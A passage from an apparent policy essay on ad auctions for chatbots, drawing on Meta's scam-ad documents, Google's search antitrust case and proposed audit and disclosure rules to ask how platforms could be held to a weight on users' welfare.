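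This is a good argument against banning advertising from chatbots altogether, but it doesn't justify selling influence over their answers, since advertisements beside the answer can pay for quality too. A cap on the amount of advertising also doesn't limit how harmful each advertisement is, because a platform could meet the cap by dropping ten harmless advertisements and keeping the one for the robot.

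### Meta's quality score and its treatment of scams

Meta's ad auction already includes something like a user term. According to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, the company combines an advertiser's bid, the chance that the user will engage, and the ad's quality and relevance into a "total value" score. The marketing agency Power Digital gives the formula as bid × estimated action rate + relevance and quality.

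Quality is an added term here, as in VCG with a user term, so the result depends on the term's size. Suppose bid times action rate is 16 cents for the robot and 12 for the cordless model. With quality scores of −3 and +2 cents, the cordless model wins by 14 to 13. If Meta halved the weight on quality, the robot would win by 14.5 to 13, and neither users nor advertisers could easily tell why. Neither description gives the weight on quality. Quality may also mean whatever keeps people using Facebook, which overlaps only partly with their welfare.

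Reuters' reporting on scam advertisements gives a better idea of how much revenue Meta was willing to give up to protect users. Besides the "penalty bids" covered in the discussion of audits, which charge suspected scammers more, the articles (on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*) describe a February 2025 internal document about the team that vetted suspicious advertisers. In the first half of that year, the team could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Another document put revenue from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months. Even if all the lost revenue had come from those advertisements, the team could have removed less than 4% of them by value. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

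Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers is more informative, because it separates how much weight a platform gives users' welfare from how well it can measure that welfare. In the second half of 2024, a dedicated team cut the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from scams and other banned advertisements from 19% to 9%. Meta then paused the team's work and later disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. On annual Chinese revenue of about $18 billion, that increase is worth roughly $1.3 billion a year. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. But Meta evidently had the means to find many more of these advertisements than it later removed.

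The evidence on penalty bids is more mixed. Lawfare argues that they may encourage Meta to accept risky advertisements, because Meta collects the penalty. In the vacuum auction, the platform likewise earns more as the weight rises from 0 to 0.49, and the robot still wins. However, Stone said that in Meta's tests, scam reports fell and total advertising revenue fell slightly. If so, the penalty stopped some sales instead of only raising their price, and Meta accepted a small loss for its users' benefit.

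Meta's documents show that a company can have an auction with a quality term and still put a low limit on what it will spend to protect users. But none of this shows how a chatbot company would behave, because scam advertisements are separate posts from outside businesses, not paid changes to an AI's answers.

### Google's control of search prices

The American antitrust case against Google concerned harm to advertisers. Justice Department trial slides (2024) quote a Google executive agreeing that "tunings", which change the weights in Google's auction formula, can affect prices. In other Justice Department slides, Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, agreed that a monopolist selling through an auction could influence the result by changing the algorithm.

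The court ruled in August 2024 that Google had charged "supracompetitive prices", above what a competitive market would allow, for text advertisements on search pages. According to excerpts from the ruling in the Justice Department's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, Google had raised these prices substantially and profitably. The advertisements had also become a worse product in some ways, because advertisers received less information about the searches that triggered them and could no longer opt out of keyword matching.

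So even professional ad buyers, who track what each click earns them, couldn't stop Google from raising their prices. A user who asks a chatbot one question about vacuum cleaners has far less information than they do. But Google was a monopolist, whereas someone who dislikes one chatbot can try another. The ruling on prices also doesn't show that Google gave searchers worse results.

The case is most relevant to chatbots because it shows that changing a formula's weights to help users and changing them to raise prices can look alike from outside. Google changed its ranking formula in 2011 to reward advertisements that satisfied users, and it could also adjust the weights in ways that raised prices. A chatbot platform that raised its user weight from 0 to 0.49 could truthfully announce that it now charged advertisers for harming users, even though the only effect in the vacuum auction was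 to raise the price of the robot recommendation from 5 to 7.94.

### What could hold a platform to a weight

The remedy in the Google antitrust case is a partial precedent for making an auctioneer disclose how it runs its auctions. DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025) reports that Google must publicly disclose any material change to its advertising auctions, and that a technical committee will help enforce the judgment for six years. Digiday's *Google won’t have to sell Chrome, after ruling in search antitrust trial* says the disclosure is meant to make prices more transparent and prevent covert manipulation. Both sides have appealed. Mulholland's *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (2026) says Google also asked the court to pause some of the remedies. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both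 sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

A similar duty for chatbots would have to cover the platform's estimates of the user's value as well as the weight. The auction multiplies the two, so halving every estimate has the same effect as halving the weight. A platform could keep its published weight at 1 while its estimates of harm fell. But publishing the estimates would make it easier for advertisers to collude. As a reasonable compromise, the platform could give its weight and estimates to an outside auditor before bidding starts. The auditor could then rerun a random sample of auctions and check both the choice of reply and what advertisers were charged.

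The auditor would also need some power over how the platform responds to its findings. Meta hired a consultant who warned that "Meta's own behaviour and policies" were fostering corruption in its Chinese advertising market, but Reuters found that the company later loosened its controls. An auditor is harder to ignore if it can publish its findings or if they trigger a penalty.

If the platform could not keep the user charge, it would have no reason to inflate it, but it would have more reason to weaken or drop the user term. At a weight of 1, the cordless model's maker pays 3, all of it for harm to the user. If that money went to an outside fund, the platform would earn nothing from the auction, compared with 5 if it dropped the user term. The rule would work only if someone else set the weight or could reliably catch a platform that lowered it.

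Consumer law already covers some of this. American rules on deceptive advertising may apply to a company's broken public promises as well as to hidden sponsorship. A clear rule like OpenAI's answer independence therefore gives a regulator something more definite to enforce than a promise to "consider users' interests". The law is much weaker against a reply that leaves out the cat hair but contains only true sentences.

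Penalties also have to be large enough to deter. A company will treat a fine as an expense if it knows that the offending advertisements bring in more. Meta expected regulatory fines of up to $1 billion for scam advertisements, according to the documents Reuters obtained. According to one of them, revenue from the riskiest category almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement.

Some current proposals don't rely on the platform to weigh users' welfare. The Youth AI Privacy Act, which US Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2026, would forbid chatbots to show advertisements to minors, according to *Monetizing Intelligence*. OpenAI says it shows advertisements only to adults, so the bill might change little in ChatGPT at first. But it would stop the company from reversing that policy when it needed revenue, and a regulator could enforce the ban without estimating how much the advertisements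 had harmed any child.
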